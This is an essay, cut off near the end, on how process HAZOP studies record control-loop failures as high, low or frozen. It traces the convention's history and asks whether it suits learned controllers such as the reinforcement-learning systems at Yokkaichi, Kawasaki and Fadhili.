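# How process HAZOP treats control system failure as a cause, and whether learned controllers fit

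## HAZOP studies, control loops and learned controllers

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review of an industrial process by a team who know it well. The team goes through the plant section by section, asks how each process variable could deviate from its intended value, and works out the consequences. Refineries, gas plants and chemical works rely on it. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says HAZOP is the most commonly used method of its kind in the world and that regulators commonly accept it.

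A HAZOP considers control systems mostly as sources of failure. For example, a valve may open when it should stay shut because the equipment that positions it has failed. The team records such failures in short phrases, such as the control loop "fails high", "fails low" or freezes at its last value. These phrases suit a controller that reads one measurement and moves one valve. Some plants now run controllers that were trained on data or in a simulator, and that read many measurements and move several valves together. HAZOP teams therefore have to decide whether the same phrases cover the ways these controllers can go wrong.

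### One row of a worksheet

A HAZOP team typically has three to eight members, including people from operations, maintenance, process engineering and control. They divide the plant into nodes, which are usually single vessels or lengths of pipe. At each node they combine a guideword with a variable to get a deviation, such as "no flow" from "No" and "flow". Primatech lists the usual guidewords as No, More, Less, As well as, Part of, Reverse and Other than. The team then brainstorms causes for the deviation and fills in the rest of the worksheet row.

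Suppose a mixture of gas and liquid enters a separator at high pressure. The gas leaves at the top, while the liquid collects at the bottom and drains through a control valve into a storage tank that can withstand only low pressure. As long as some liquid stays in the separator, it keeps gas out of the drain line. One row for this vessel might read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section of plant (node) | High-pressure separator and its liquid outlet |
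| Guideword and variable | Less + level |
| Deviation | Low level in the separator |
| Cause | Level control loop fails and the outlet valve opens fully |
| Consequence | The liquid drains away, high-pressure gas blows through into the tank, the tank ruptures and the gas ignites |
| Safeguards | Low-level alarm and operator response; separate low-level trip that closes a shutdown valve; relief valve on the tank |
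| Action | Confirm that the relief valve can pass all the gas that a fully open outlet valve would let through |

The consequence entry describes what would happen if none of the safeguards worked. Teams write it this way deliberately, because an entry such as "alarm sounds, operator closes valve" would leave out the burst tank and therefore the reason for having the relief valve. The team then lists the safeguards, judges whether they are enough, and asks for an action if they are not.

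HAZOP guidewords prompt a team to consider deviations, such as reverse flow or contamination, that nobody would otherwise have raised. They don't prompt for causes in the same way, so the causes a team records depend on what its members know. For that reason, Primatech wants a control systems engineer on the team and treats the control scheme as a critical part of the design intent. But the method doesn't require a team to break down a cause such as "level control loop fails" any further.

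### The parts of a control loop

The separator's level control loop has a sensor, which measures the level; a set point, which is the level the operators want; a controller, which compares the two; and a valve, which the controller opens or closes. Most single loops use a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its rule fits on one line:

u = u₀ + K · [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt ]

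Here u is the valve opening, u₀ its starting value, and e the measured level minus the set point. An engineer chooses the three constants K, Tᵢ and T_d. If the set point is 50%, the level reads 55% and K is 2, the first term opens the valve by 10 percentage points at once. If the reading stays at 55% and Tᵢ is ten minutes, the second term adds another 10 points every ten minutes. The third term responds to how fast the level is changing, and many level loops leave it out.

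If the sensor sticks at 55%, the error never goes away, the integral term keeps growing, and the valve ends up fully open whatever the true level is. A small fault in one instrument has then produced the cause listed in the worksheet row. Many single-loop faults end with the valve fully open, fully closed or stuck where it was, which is part of the reason the short list of failure modes has worked so well.

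### Control, shutdown and relief

The level loop belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant. In a large plant this is usually a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and operator screens. According to guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the BPCS is meant to keep the plant within normal operating limits.

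A safety instrumented system (SIS), by contrast, takes no action most of the time. It trips the process when a variable passes a limit, for example by closing a shutdown valve on the separator's outlet. HSE distinguishes such trips from interlocks, which block an operator or a controller from taking an action that could start a hazard. An interlock releases itself when conditions allow, but a trip should stay tripped until someone resets it, unless the designer can justify otherwise.

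The relief valve on the tank is simpler than either. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the tank pushes it open, so it needs no signal. But it protects the tank only against flows up to its capacity.

The stuck sensor shows why plants keep these systems apart. If the low-level alarm used the same sensor, it would also read 55% and would not sound while the separator emptied. HSE applies the same reasoning to shared logic, power supplies, wiring routes and even maintenance procedures and staff, and recommends diverse technology, such as relief valves. It also expects designers to have considered the failure modes of an ordinary control system wherever its failure could increase the demand on the safety system. Listing those failure modes is fairly quick for a PID loop, but it is much less clear what the list should contain for a learned controller.

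Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes the serious scenarios from a HAZOP and roughly estimates their frequency. The analyst estimates how often a cause occurs, to the nearest power of ten, multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. Only independent protection layers (IPLs) count, meaning safeguards that work regardless of the cause and of what the other safeguards do. The separator's trip qualifies if it has its own sensor and valve, but an alarm on the controller's sensor does not. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) notes that the 2016 edition of this international HAZOP standard mentions using the two methods together. Because LOPA starts from the causes on the HAZOP worksheet, it leaves out any failure the team did not record.

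### How a learned controller differs

An engineer who knows the three constants of a PID loop can work out by hand what the valve will do for any history of the level. A learned controller's rule, or its model of the process, is encoded in a large set of fitted numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, and the practical way to find out what the controller does in a given situation is to run it. It is also usually multivariable, meaning that it reads many measurements and sets many outputs together, so the position of one valve depends on readings from all over the unit.

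In the most direct design, a trained network takes in measurements and outputs valve positions. Such networks are commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a simulated plant, scores the results with a reward function, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The algorithm with the longest public record in chemical plants is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP is a kernel method, which works by comparing the present situation with sampled ones, and not a neural network, but the difference hardly matters for how it operates a valve. An article by a Yokogawa vice president, Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial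 Intelligence* (2023), reports about 30 training trials on a simulator. In the announcement Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute calls the design of the reward function the key to the method. Engineers therefore use their judgement to design the reward function and the simulator, where they used to use it to set tuning constants.

The other common design keeps a conventional optimiser and puts the learned part inside it, as a model of the process. This is a form of model predictive control. At each step the optimiser looks for the sequence of valve moves that minimises something like

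Σ (predicted level − target)² + λ · Σ (change in valve opening)²

subject to limits on the valve and on the level. It sends out the first move, takes new measurements and starts again. The constant λ sets how much it costs to move the valve. In the older versions the predictions come from equations that engineers fitted in plant tests; in the learned version they come from a network.

In the direct design, a bad network output goes straight to the valve. In the predictive design, a bad model leads the optimiser to choose moves that are wrong for the plant. The optimiser still keeps the valve opening within its limits because it sets the opening itself, but it can only keep the *predicted* level within limits, so the actual level may go outside them. Either design can produce a poor output even when every component is in working order, and experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

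A HAZOP team examines a controller of this kind in pieces, considering each valve when it reaches the node that valve belongs to. Primatech recommends adding global nodes for events that affect several parts of the plant, such as a power failure, and points out that some scenarios have causes in more than one node. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition of IEC 61882 adds a caution that in a highly interlinked system the team may not follow every consequence through, and that a more rigorous analysis might be necessary. Both pieces of advice seem to apply to a controller that links a dozen valves through one calculation, though neither is about learned controllers.

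### Writing to valves and writing set points

In a hazard study, where a learned controller sends its output matters at least as much as how it works inside. Yokogawa (2022) separates three uses of AI in plant control. In the first, which the company calls autonomous control, the AI directly sets the manipulated variable, generally the valve. In the second, it enters set points into existing loops, as operators otherwise would. In the third, it only suggests set points to a person. Conventional advanced process control (APC) mostly works in the second way, passing set points to PID loops.

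In the separator example, a learned controller with direct control sends "65% open" to the outlet valve. A learned supervisory controller sends "hold the level at 45%" to the level loop, which adjusts the valve to do so. If the learned controller freezes under direct control, the valve stays at 65% while the inflow changes, and the separator either fills or empties. Under supervisory control, the loop keeps holding the level at 45%, which may be wasteful but is probably safe.

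Plants usually put two kinds of limit on such outputs. A clamp sets the highest and lowest values, and a rate limit sets how fast the value may change. If a valve signal is clamped between 20% and 70%, the controller cannot open the valve fully, so the worst-case gas flow is smaller than the flow assumed in the worksheet row. With a rate limit of 2 percentage points a minute, the controller needs 25 minutes to cross that range, which gives someone time to notice what is happening. However, a real disturbance may require a valve position outside the clamp or a faster move than the rate limit allows.

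When the same limits are applied to a set point, a clamp of 40% to 60% bounds the loop's target level, but the valve can still move anywhere between shut and fully open. A rate limit slows changes in the target, not the valve's movement. Anyone who reads "output clamped" in a project document therefore needs to find out which output is meant before crediting the clamp. The limit's location also matters, because a clamp in the BPCS still works when the learned controller fails, while one inside the learned controller's own software may fail with it.

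### Learned controllers in service

The best-documented case is a butadiene distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials, which was JSR's elastomers business until April 2022. The column separates substances with close boiling points and uses as much waste heat as it can, though the supply varies. Weather also disturbs it. The plant had tried and failed to automate two key valves with its DCS and with APC, so operators set them by hand. FKDPP therefore replaced manual control rather than a PID loop. Before the change, a HAZOP team would most naturally have attributed a wrong position of either valve to operator error.

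Yokogawa and the plant introduced the controller in stages. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) carries official case examples from 2021 that describe the project when it was still advisory. The controller read process data such as the feed to the column, temperatures and the amounts of product. Its training data came from a simulator and its test data from the previous year of real operation. The developers limited its output range to the equipment's safe operating specifications, and operators decided whether to use the values it gave. The advisory stage was useful because a test on past data shows what the controller would have done, but not how the plant would have responded, since the recorded data reflect the operators' actions.

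The AI then had direct control for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa lists the protections for that test: the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, the controller worked through Yokogawa's own CENTUM VP control system, and the two companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa says it cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, counting the steam that the plant had been using to hold the liquid level.

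In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the plant has safety instrumentation and that they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. Operators had normally controlled these two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on their staying in practice. According to the same interview, the controller holds the level within 5% of its target, and the next aim is 2%. The interview also reports that operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

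Yokogawa's accounts do not quite agree on whether the control model stayed the same after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The customer story says that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown, and that staff were working on another. The accounts may describe different shutdowns. Either way, the rule that moves the valves has changed at least once, and a HAZOP worksheet that lists only "AI controller fails" would not show the change.

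Where such a controller runs is also changing. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes a separate "Control AI Station" that exchanges data with the DCS over OPC, a standard industrial data link. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, as announced in its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that the AI in this version is a block inside the field control station, which also executes the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. If so, a broken link to a separate station is no longer a possible cause, but one hardware fault could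 disable both the learned controller and the PID loops beside it.

In a larger installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the agents were introduced in three phases, starting with training on a simulator, followed by integration with CENTUM VP to use the plant's existing safety functions. The company reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced these results in October 2025. The announcement does not give the number of valves, the limits on them or the way operators take over. All three would matter in a HAZOP because hydrogen sulphide is so toxic.

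Among these cases, the learned controller at the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki adjusts the most valves. This AI system, from ENEOS and the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, has run the crude distillation unit since January 2024. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports 930 sensors and 24 key operating factors, and says the system adjusts 13 valves at the same time, including during the switch from one crude oil to another. The companies report better stability and efficiency than under manual operation. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the system as in regular operation on this unit and on a butadiene extraction unit. The parent company, ENEOS Holdings, still presented the crude unit as its leading example of AI in *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026).

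The best public source for the limits on the ENEOS system is the 2021 case examples from FDMA, which predate the crude unit's start-up. They describe a network trained on historical data to predict future product properties and flows, and a system that used the network to choose operating parameters and applied them directly to the plant. The developers aimed to keep the system's outputs within the safe operating range and to have it signal when the plant had moved outside the conditions in its training data. Separate logic could overwrite its output, and the interlocks and alarms were independent of it.

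Those case examples refer to "operating parameters" and the 2024 announcement refers to valves, but neither makes clear whether the 13 signals go directly to the valves or to the set points of the loops that move them. If they go directly to the valves, the column's safeguards have to cope with 13 valve positions that come from a single calculation. If they go to set points, 13 PID loops still sit between the AI and the valves. Each loop can hold its target if the AI stops, but it will also follow a bad target.

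## Why control failures are recorded as high, low or frozen

A HAZOP team that took the 13 valves of the ENEOS crude unit one by one in the usual way would write two or three rows for each, covering the loop failing high, failing low and, on some worksheets, freezing. Engineers who use this method know that instruments can fail in other ways, but they argue that a team has limited attention, that most loop faults push the process one way or the other, and that a row for each direction brings out the consequences worth discussing. The New Zealand consultant Colin Feltoe (2008) makes this case in *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP*, drawing on about 100 studies in which he used the method.

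### A method for plants in steady state

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed HAZOP in the 1960s, when it was having trouble with large new plants. Crawley (2018) recounts in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that one para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and that ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up. In 1964 one of the company's divisions applied method study, a technique of systematic questioning, to the design of a phenol plant. By 1968 the technique was ready for a trial on a boiler plant, and several ICI engineers, including H. G. Lawley, then refined it. Lawley published "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis" in 1974, and the Chemical Industries Association published its guide in 1977.

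The division that started this work specialised in large continuous plants, and Crawley says the original intent was to examine them in steady state. In steady state each loop has one value to hold, so a team can describe a failure by whether the process ends up above or below that value. Computer control and changing conditions entered the guidance late. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' best-practice guide had no chapter on computer-controlled processes until its second edition, in 2008, and peer reviewers of the 2015 edition still thought process dynamics needed more attention.

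HAZOP also starts from deviations rather than component failures. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) contrasts it in this respect with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which examines how components fail. In HAZOP, a faulty controller comes up only when somebody names it as the cause of a deviation.

ICI preferred this kind of questioning to lists of known hazards. In February 1977 Trevor Kletz, who edited ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, explained that people miss hazards that are not on their checklist, and that adding more hazards to fix this makes the list so long that people become reluctant to use it. A stock list of loop failures in the cause column is a small checklist, so it has the same weakness.

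### How instruments failed

Engineers were sorting control failures by direction before HAZOP existed. A. H. Isaac's *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, given at a 1960 symposium on chemical hazards, discussed pneumatic loops, which send signals as air pressure. In a pneumatic valve, a spring pushes against the air, so if the air supply fails, the spring drives the valve fully open or fully shut, whichever the designer chose. If neither position was clearly safe, the designer could fit a "stay-put" lock that held the valve where it was.

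A lost measurement could have much the same effect. Isaac's example is a gas-fired furnace with a transmitter that sends 3 pounds per square inch for the lowest temperature and 15 for the highest. If the air fails at the transmitter, the signal looks like a very low temperature, and the controller raises the fuel to maximum. To get the opposite result, makers of electrical temperature controllers fitted a "burn-out" device that simulated a high temperature when the thermocouple circuit broke, so that the controller shut the valve.

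Kletz's newsletter describes a technician who produced the same effect by accident. He meant to test an alarm on one furnace but disconnected a lead belonging to the furnace beside it. Without its temperature signal, the second furnace appeared to be overheating, so its controller shut off the fuel gas and the furnace tripped.

Samuel Anyakora (1971), in *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*, measured how often process instruments failed. For a doctorate at Loughborough under F. P. Lees, he reviewed job tickets from three chemical works, covering about 9,500 instruments and about 4,500 instrument-years of operation. He counted an instrument as failed if it was not working to the process operator's satisfaction.

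| Part of the loop | Number surveyed | Faults per instrument per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid level measurement | 421 | 1.70 |
| Pressure measurement | 233 | 1.41 |
| Fluid flow measurement | 1,942 | 1.14 |
| Temperature measurement | 2,579 | 0.35 |
| Control valve | 1,531 | 0.60 |
| Controller | 1,192 | 0.29 |

On these figures, a level loop made of average parts would have had about 2.6 faults a year, roughly two-thirds of them in the measurement and one in nine in the controller. In a temperature loop, the valve would have had the most faults. The controller figure counts faults in pneumatic and electronic hardware, so it does not show how often a learned controller would choose a bad output.

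Dirt and corrosion explain much of the spread in fault rates. At the largest works, instruments in contact with process fluids averaged 1.15 faults a year, and those not in contact averaged 0.31. Anyakora could not separate pneumatic from electronic instruments in the data, but thought any difference between them was small compared with the effect of the environment. Engineers therefore had no obvious reason to keep a separate list of failures for each technology.

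Operators' comments on the tickets show what the failed instruments did. A boiler steam flowmeter read full scale, an air flowmeter read zero, a level transmitter gave a constant reading and a valve stuck open. Anyakora concluded that most of the failures were "hard-over", meaning that a signal had gone to an extreme such as zero or full scale. But other comments describe a temperature reading "walking all over" and a valve that seemed to have reversed its action. He also printed 25 comments about valve positioners, which move a valve to the position set by the controller, and six mention a flow or level that was swinging, hunting, cycling or otherwise unsteady. He chose the comments as typical rather than at random, so six in 25 is not a failure rate, but oscillation was evidently a familiar complaint.

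In a later review, *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, Lees wrote that the most obvious result of an instrument failure is a control loop that moves in the dangerous direction or a trip that fails to danger. For a single valve, "high", "low" and "frozen" sum up this experience fairly well. "High" and "low" represent hard-over failures, in which the valve goes to one end of its travel, and, more loosely, smaller errors in the same direction, assuming that a larger error does more harm. "Frozen" covers everything that sticks. None of the three covers oscillation or reversed loops.

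Nobody seems to have recorded that the convention arose this way. Crawley names the people who devised the method, but not the person who first wrote "fails high" on a worksheet, and no known document connects Anyakora's survey with the practice. The link is plausible because the symptoms in the survey match those recorded on worksheets, and ICI's engineers and Lees published in the same circles.

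Because of how Anyakora defined failure, the table also omits errors that nobody suspected. Operators have no reason to complain about an instrument that looks right, so a transmitter with a steady error might never be reported on a job ticket. Some errors were found when operators asked for a calibration, and he counted those above 2% of full scale as failures. Feltoe regards unsuspected errors as the worst case.

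### Feltoe's debutaniser worksheet

Feltoe changes the order of a HAZOP. For each line on the drawing, the team first lists and works through the ways the equipment and controls can fail, and only then applies the guidewords to find anything left over. His example is a debutaniser, a column that boils butane and lighter gases out of condensate (a light liquid hydrocarbon). Controller FC-1 sets the feed flow, LC-1 holds the level at the bottom of the column, and TC-1 holds the temperature on a tray near the bottom to limit the butane left in the product.

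The worksheet for this line lists 14 failures before the guidewords begin. Eight are loop failures, with each of four loops failing high and failing low. The other six are failed level switches, relief valve faults and leaking heat exchangers. The guidewords add only three more causes: a wrong set point from the operator, an open or leaking drain, and loss of feed. Feltoe filled in the following loop rows.

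| Cause | Deviation | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-1 fails high | Low flow | Reduced throughput, not significant | Low |
| FC-1 fails low | High flow | Column may flood; off-specification products and costly reprocessing | High |
| LC-1 fails high | Low level | Reboiler tubes uncovered and may fail; vapour overpressures the storage tank | High |
| LC-1 fails low | High level | Damage to the column's trays | Low |
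| TC-1 fails high | Low temperature | Too much butane in the condensate; butane vents from storage | Medium |

In the top row, "high" refers to the reading, which is why a flow controller that fails high gives a low flow. When FC-1's transmitter reads higher than the true flow, the controller closes the feed valve to bring the reading back to the set point, and the true flow drops. A high reading makes LC-1 open the outlet valve, which drains the column, and makes TC-1 cut the heat.

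### Three meanings of "fails high"

Another team could use the same words for the controller's output signal or for the valve. The signal's effect also varies, because some valves open as it rises and others close. The table shows what each meaning implies for a feed valve under flow control and an outlet valve under level control.

| What is high | Feed flow loop | Bottom level loop |
|---|---|---|
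| The reading | Valve closes, low flow | Valve opens, low level |
| The controller output, if a rising signal opens the valve | Valve opens, high flow | Valve opens, low level |
| The controller output, if a rising signal closes the valve | Valve closes, low flow | Valve closes, high level |
| The valve position | Valve open, high flow | Valve open, low level |

A high reading and a high valve position have opposite effects in the feed loop but the same effect in the level loop, so a team that had worked only on level loops might never notice that its members meant different things by "fails high". Feltoe's row for "LC-1 fails high" contains both usages, since one of its safeguards is a storage vent sized for the level control valve failing open.

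If the team completes the rows for both "high" and "low", the ambiguity does little harm, because the two rows cover both directions and a misreading only swaps their labels. It causes more problems when a team fills in one row and skips the other as unimportant. Someone who took "FC-1 fails high" to mean an open valve would expect flooding, which Feltoe's worksheet rates as a high risk, but would find "not significant" instead.

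The choice of safeguards is a more serious matter because it depends on which part has failed. If the feed valve sticks open, FC-1's transmitter still works and an alarm on it will show the high flow. If the transmitter reads low, the controller opens the valve and the flow is also high, but an alarm on that transmitter will not show it. A row that contains only "FC-1 fails, high flow" could therefore lead a team to credit the alarm for both faults when it works only for the first.

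Some recent worksheets avoid the problem by treating the reading and the command as separate items. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) includes a worksheet for spillway gates that does this. One row covers a water level reading below the true level, which keeps the gates closed when they should open. Another covers a command for too small an opening, with a logic error among the listed causes. A third covers a spurious or corrupted signal that moves the gates erratically. A team can therefore identify more than high, low and frozen failures if it applies the guidewords to the signals themselves.

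Other worksheets are less specific than Feltoe's. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) includes a partial worksheet for a reactor that lists "BPCS failure" as a cause, alongside an outlet valve fully closed and an inlet valve stuck fully open. A reader cannot tell from "BPCS failure" which way any valve moved. "Fails high" would be hardly more informative for a learned controller with 13 outputs, because one high reading might open some valves and close others.

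### Why Feltoe starts with the transmitter

Feltoe does not list control valve failures separately. He argues that transmitter failures already cover them and are the loop's worst case, "since the operator will have no idea it has happened".

His explanation uses a vessel that separates liquid from gas, with a level controller that varies the speed of the pump removing the liquid. Suppose the set point is 50% and the transmitter reads 20 points too high. The controller removes liquid until the reading is 50%, at which point the true level is 30%, and the operator's screen shows a loop exactly on target. In general,

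true level = set point − offset

so the reading stays normal however wrong the level is. Something that made the pump run too fast would also lower the level, but a healthy transmitter would show the fall.

However, "fails high" also describes a transmitter stuck at 100%. The reading never returns to the set point, so the controller runs the pump at full speed and empties the vessel, while the screen shows a reading that should make any operator suspicious. An offset of 20 points is much harder to notice, but it leaves the vessel 30% full. Only an offset as large as the set point would empty the vessel while the reading stayed normal.

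Feltoe's row for LC-1 seems to combine a level low enough to uncover the reboiler tubes with a fault that the operator cannot see. This is reasonable caution for a single loop, and Anyakora's figures give it some support, since level and flow measurements failed more often than valves. But the argument depends on the controller responding correctly to a bad reading. It does not apply to a controller that has good readings and chooses a bad output, because the readings would then show the operator where the process was going.

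### Frozen outputs

Feltoe's debutaniser worksheet has no row for a loop that freezes. The omission is understandable, because a frozen output is a different kind of cause from one that fails high or low. The entry does appear elsewhere, for example in the spillway worksheet, where a controller that loses its level signal may open the gates or hold them in their last position.

A valve that goes fully open disturbs the process at once, but one that freezes in steady state is already in the right position, so it does no harm until something else changes. For example, a separator might have liquid entering and leaving at 2 cubic metres a minute, a cross-section of 4 square metres, and 1 metre between the normal level and the high-level trip. If the outlet valve freezes and the inflow then rises by 10%, the extra 0.2 cubic metres a minute fills the remaining 4 cubic metres in 20 minutes. If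 the inflow falls by 10% instead, the separator slowly drains towards gas blow-through. The same fault can therefore lead to opposite deviations, and a team cannot fill in the consequence column until it has decided which change follows the freeze.

The second event also affects the frequency. If a loop freezes f times a year, harmful changes arrive at random at a rate d, and it takes a time T for someone to find the fault, then

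frequency of harm = f · (1 − e^(−dT))

If such a change happens once a week and the fault takes eight hours to find, about one freeze in 20 does harm. If nobody finds the fault for a week, the proportion rises to nearly two in three. This reduction does not apply to a loop that drives its valve to one end, because that failure can do harm without a second event. The second event after a freeze may be an ordinary change of feed, so a team cannot dismiss the combination as two independent faults at once.

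The formula assumes that freezes and process changes are independent, but Isaac warned that the conditions that lead to a failure are often exceptional. A valve with a stay-put lock may well have been at an extreme position, correcting some disturbance, when the air failed. Suppose the separator's valve has opened to 90% to clear a surge of liquid and freezes there. When the surge ends, the inflow returns to normal and the vessel drains. The harm then comes from the return to normal, which is almost certain to happen. A reactor whose computer held its outputs overheated in much the same way.

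The word "frozen" is also ambiguous. A frozen output keeps the valve still, but a frozen reading does so only if it froze exactly at the set point. The level sensor stuck at 55%, for example, eventually drove its valve fully open, so the result belonged under "high" or "low".

Teams can remove the second event by assuming that the valve sticks in the worst position. *Sample Checklists* (2019), from Feltoe's firm Safety Solutions, makes this assumption, and also treats the valve separately despite his remark about repetition. It includes the question of whether the design can cope with a valve that sticks in the position opposite to its intended failure position, or in whichever other position the team considers most undesirable. Another question covers a valve that fails open while its bypass is half open, which lets through more flow than the valve alone could pass.

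In *The Role of HAZOPS in Getting It Right First Time* (1990), Lihou drew on his studies in the chemical, offshore and water industries and identified a sticking level control valve as the cause of gas breakthrough from high-pressure separators. He recommended avoiding such systems or, failing that, building the downstream equipment for the full upstream pressure or providing a high-integrity protective system. None of these measures depends on where the valve sticks.

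### A list that a team can finish

The practical reason for keeping the list short is fatigue. Feltoe describes teams that spend weeks on 100 or more piping and instrumentation diagrams, until seeing "High Flow" for the 57th time brings on what he calls "analysis paralysis". Crawley reports that mental fatigue can set in after less than five minutes, and that the leader must then stop, even halfway through a node. The debutaniser line has four loops, so each extra failure mode would add four rows. Adding frozen, oscillating and reversed to high and low would increase the loop rows from eight to 20, most of them with consequences the team had already discussed.

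Feltoe answers the objection that the list is too crude by asking the team to consider the effects of a failure and leave its detailed failure modes for later. If the consequences are serious and the failure seems likely enough, someone can analyse its modes as an action from the HAZOP. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it relies on the high and low rows to show which loops need that analysis. "FC-1 fails high" is marked "not significant", so nobody would look further into it. The team would examine a feed flow that swung up and down, or that dropped just as another valve opened, only if somebody thought of it unprompted.

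Feltoe says his belief that the method reduces omissions is subjective, though supported by his own experience and by clients' comments. He concedes that a ready-made list can inhibit lateral thinking, but doubts that much lateral thinking happens after a few days of HAZOP.

For conventional loops, the labels "high" and "low" also help analysts trace faults. *Reasoning with failures* (2020) presents a formal method for checking the programs in safety instrumented systems, and sorts sensor faults into "reading too high" and "reading too low". An analyst starts from a dangerous output and works backwards through the program, block by block, to the sensor faults that could produce it. This is easiest when a higher input always moves the output in the same direction. A PID loop with fixed settings behaves this way. For example, a higher level reading opens the outlet valve further if everything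 else stays the same. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* reports that PID accounts for 98% of feedback control across more than 50,000 manufacturing facilities, so the labels suit nearly all the loops a HAZOP team is likely to meet.

A neural network need not always move a valve in the same direction when a reading rises. If the level reading rises, it may open the valve when the feed is heavy and close it when the feed is light. The team could still write "transmitter reads high" as the cause, but it could not fill in the deviation without knowing the other readings and what the network does with them.

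### The premise that the design is correct

One of Feltoe's five "truths" about HAZOP is that it does not challenge the accuracy of the design. The team assumes that all calculations and design decisions are right. It does not raise a wrongly sized valve or pump as a failure, because the project's design checks should deal with that.

The short list seems complete largely because of the premise that the control rule and its tuning are correct. If they are, a loop can go wrong only when a part fails, someone enters a bad set point or the process goes beyond what the loop can handle. "High", "low" and "frozen" describe part failures, while the guidewords cover set-point errors and loss of feed in Feltoe's worksheet.

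HAZOP teams do not always keep to the premise. Lihou found that they quite often raised fundamental questions about a unit's control philosophy and sometimes doubted whether its interlocks and trips would work. He thought an earlier concept study should normally settle such matters, but he also listed changes to instrumentation or control logic among the usual kinds of HAZOP action. Crawley gives an example from drilling, where a 1984 HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform found that a large inflow of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, and the designers made the seal deeper. Feltoe accepts that a good HAZOP will expose an inadequate design review. His premise is best read as a rule about how a team should spend its time, which experienced teams break when they see something wrong.

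The rule causes few problems for a PID loop, because a control engineer can check the three constants and the direction the valve moves. The design of a learned controller includes the training data, the simulator and the reward function. If the network opens a valve too far in conditions its training did not cover, nothing has broken. On Feltoe's premise, the fault is in the design and is the responsibility of whoever tested the network before the HAZOP began.

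The short list is defensible when the harm comes from one valve going too far in one direction. If a valve is too far open, the row for an open valve already gives the consequence and the safeguards, whatever the reason.

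## The case for assuming any output the actuators allow

The open-valve row applies no matter what opened the valve. The any-output assumption extends this reasoning to the whole controller. Under this assumption, the controller may send any output its actuators allow, so a hazard study does not need to examine how the controller chooses.

Pressure, heat and reactive chemicals cause the damage, and a controller can release them only through its actuators. In the separator example, the worst it can do to the storage tank is open the outlet valve fully. If the tank and its relief valve can handle all the gas that then flows through, they can handle whatever a PID loop, a neural network or an intruder does with that valve.

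Assuming any output the actuators allow is attractive for learned controllers because a HAZOP team cannot interpret their fitted numbers. It also saves work when engineers replace the control model, as they did at least once at Yokkaichi. On this view, a new model needs no new hazard study as long as the valves, limits and safeguards stay the same.

### The formal argument

Let 𝒰 be the set of all output sequences that the actuator limits permit, covering every output at every moment. Let C(u, d) be the consequence, after the safeguards have acted, when the outputs follow the sequence u under process conditions d. A particular controller π produces some sequence u_π. Then, for any conditions d,

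if C(u, d) is tolerable for every u in 𝒰, and u_π is in 𝒰, then C(u_π, d) is tolerable.

The inference is valid for any controller. A controller that reacts to measurements will produce different sequences under different conditions, but they all belong to 𝒰. The premise is hard to establish, because nobody can test every sequence.

*Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) shows how to bound what an attacker could do to a simple process after taking over its control signals. The method considers every state the plant could reach if each input took any value within its limits at each time step. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so the paper calculates an ellipsoid that is certain to enclose it. If the ellipsoid contains none of the dangerous states, such as a pressure above the vessel's rating, no sequence of inputs within those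 limits can reach them.

A process with one variable and one input shows how this works:

x_{k+1} = a · x_k + u_k, with |u_k| ≤ m

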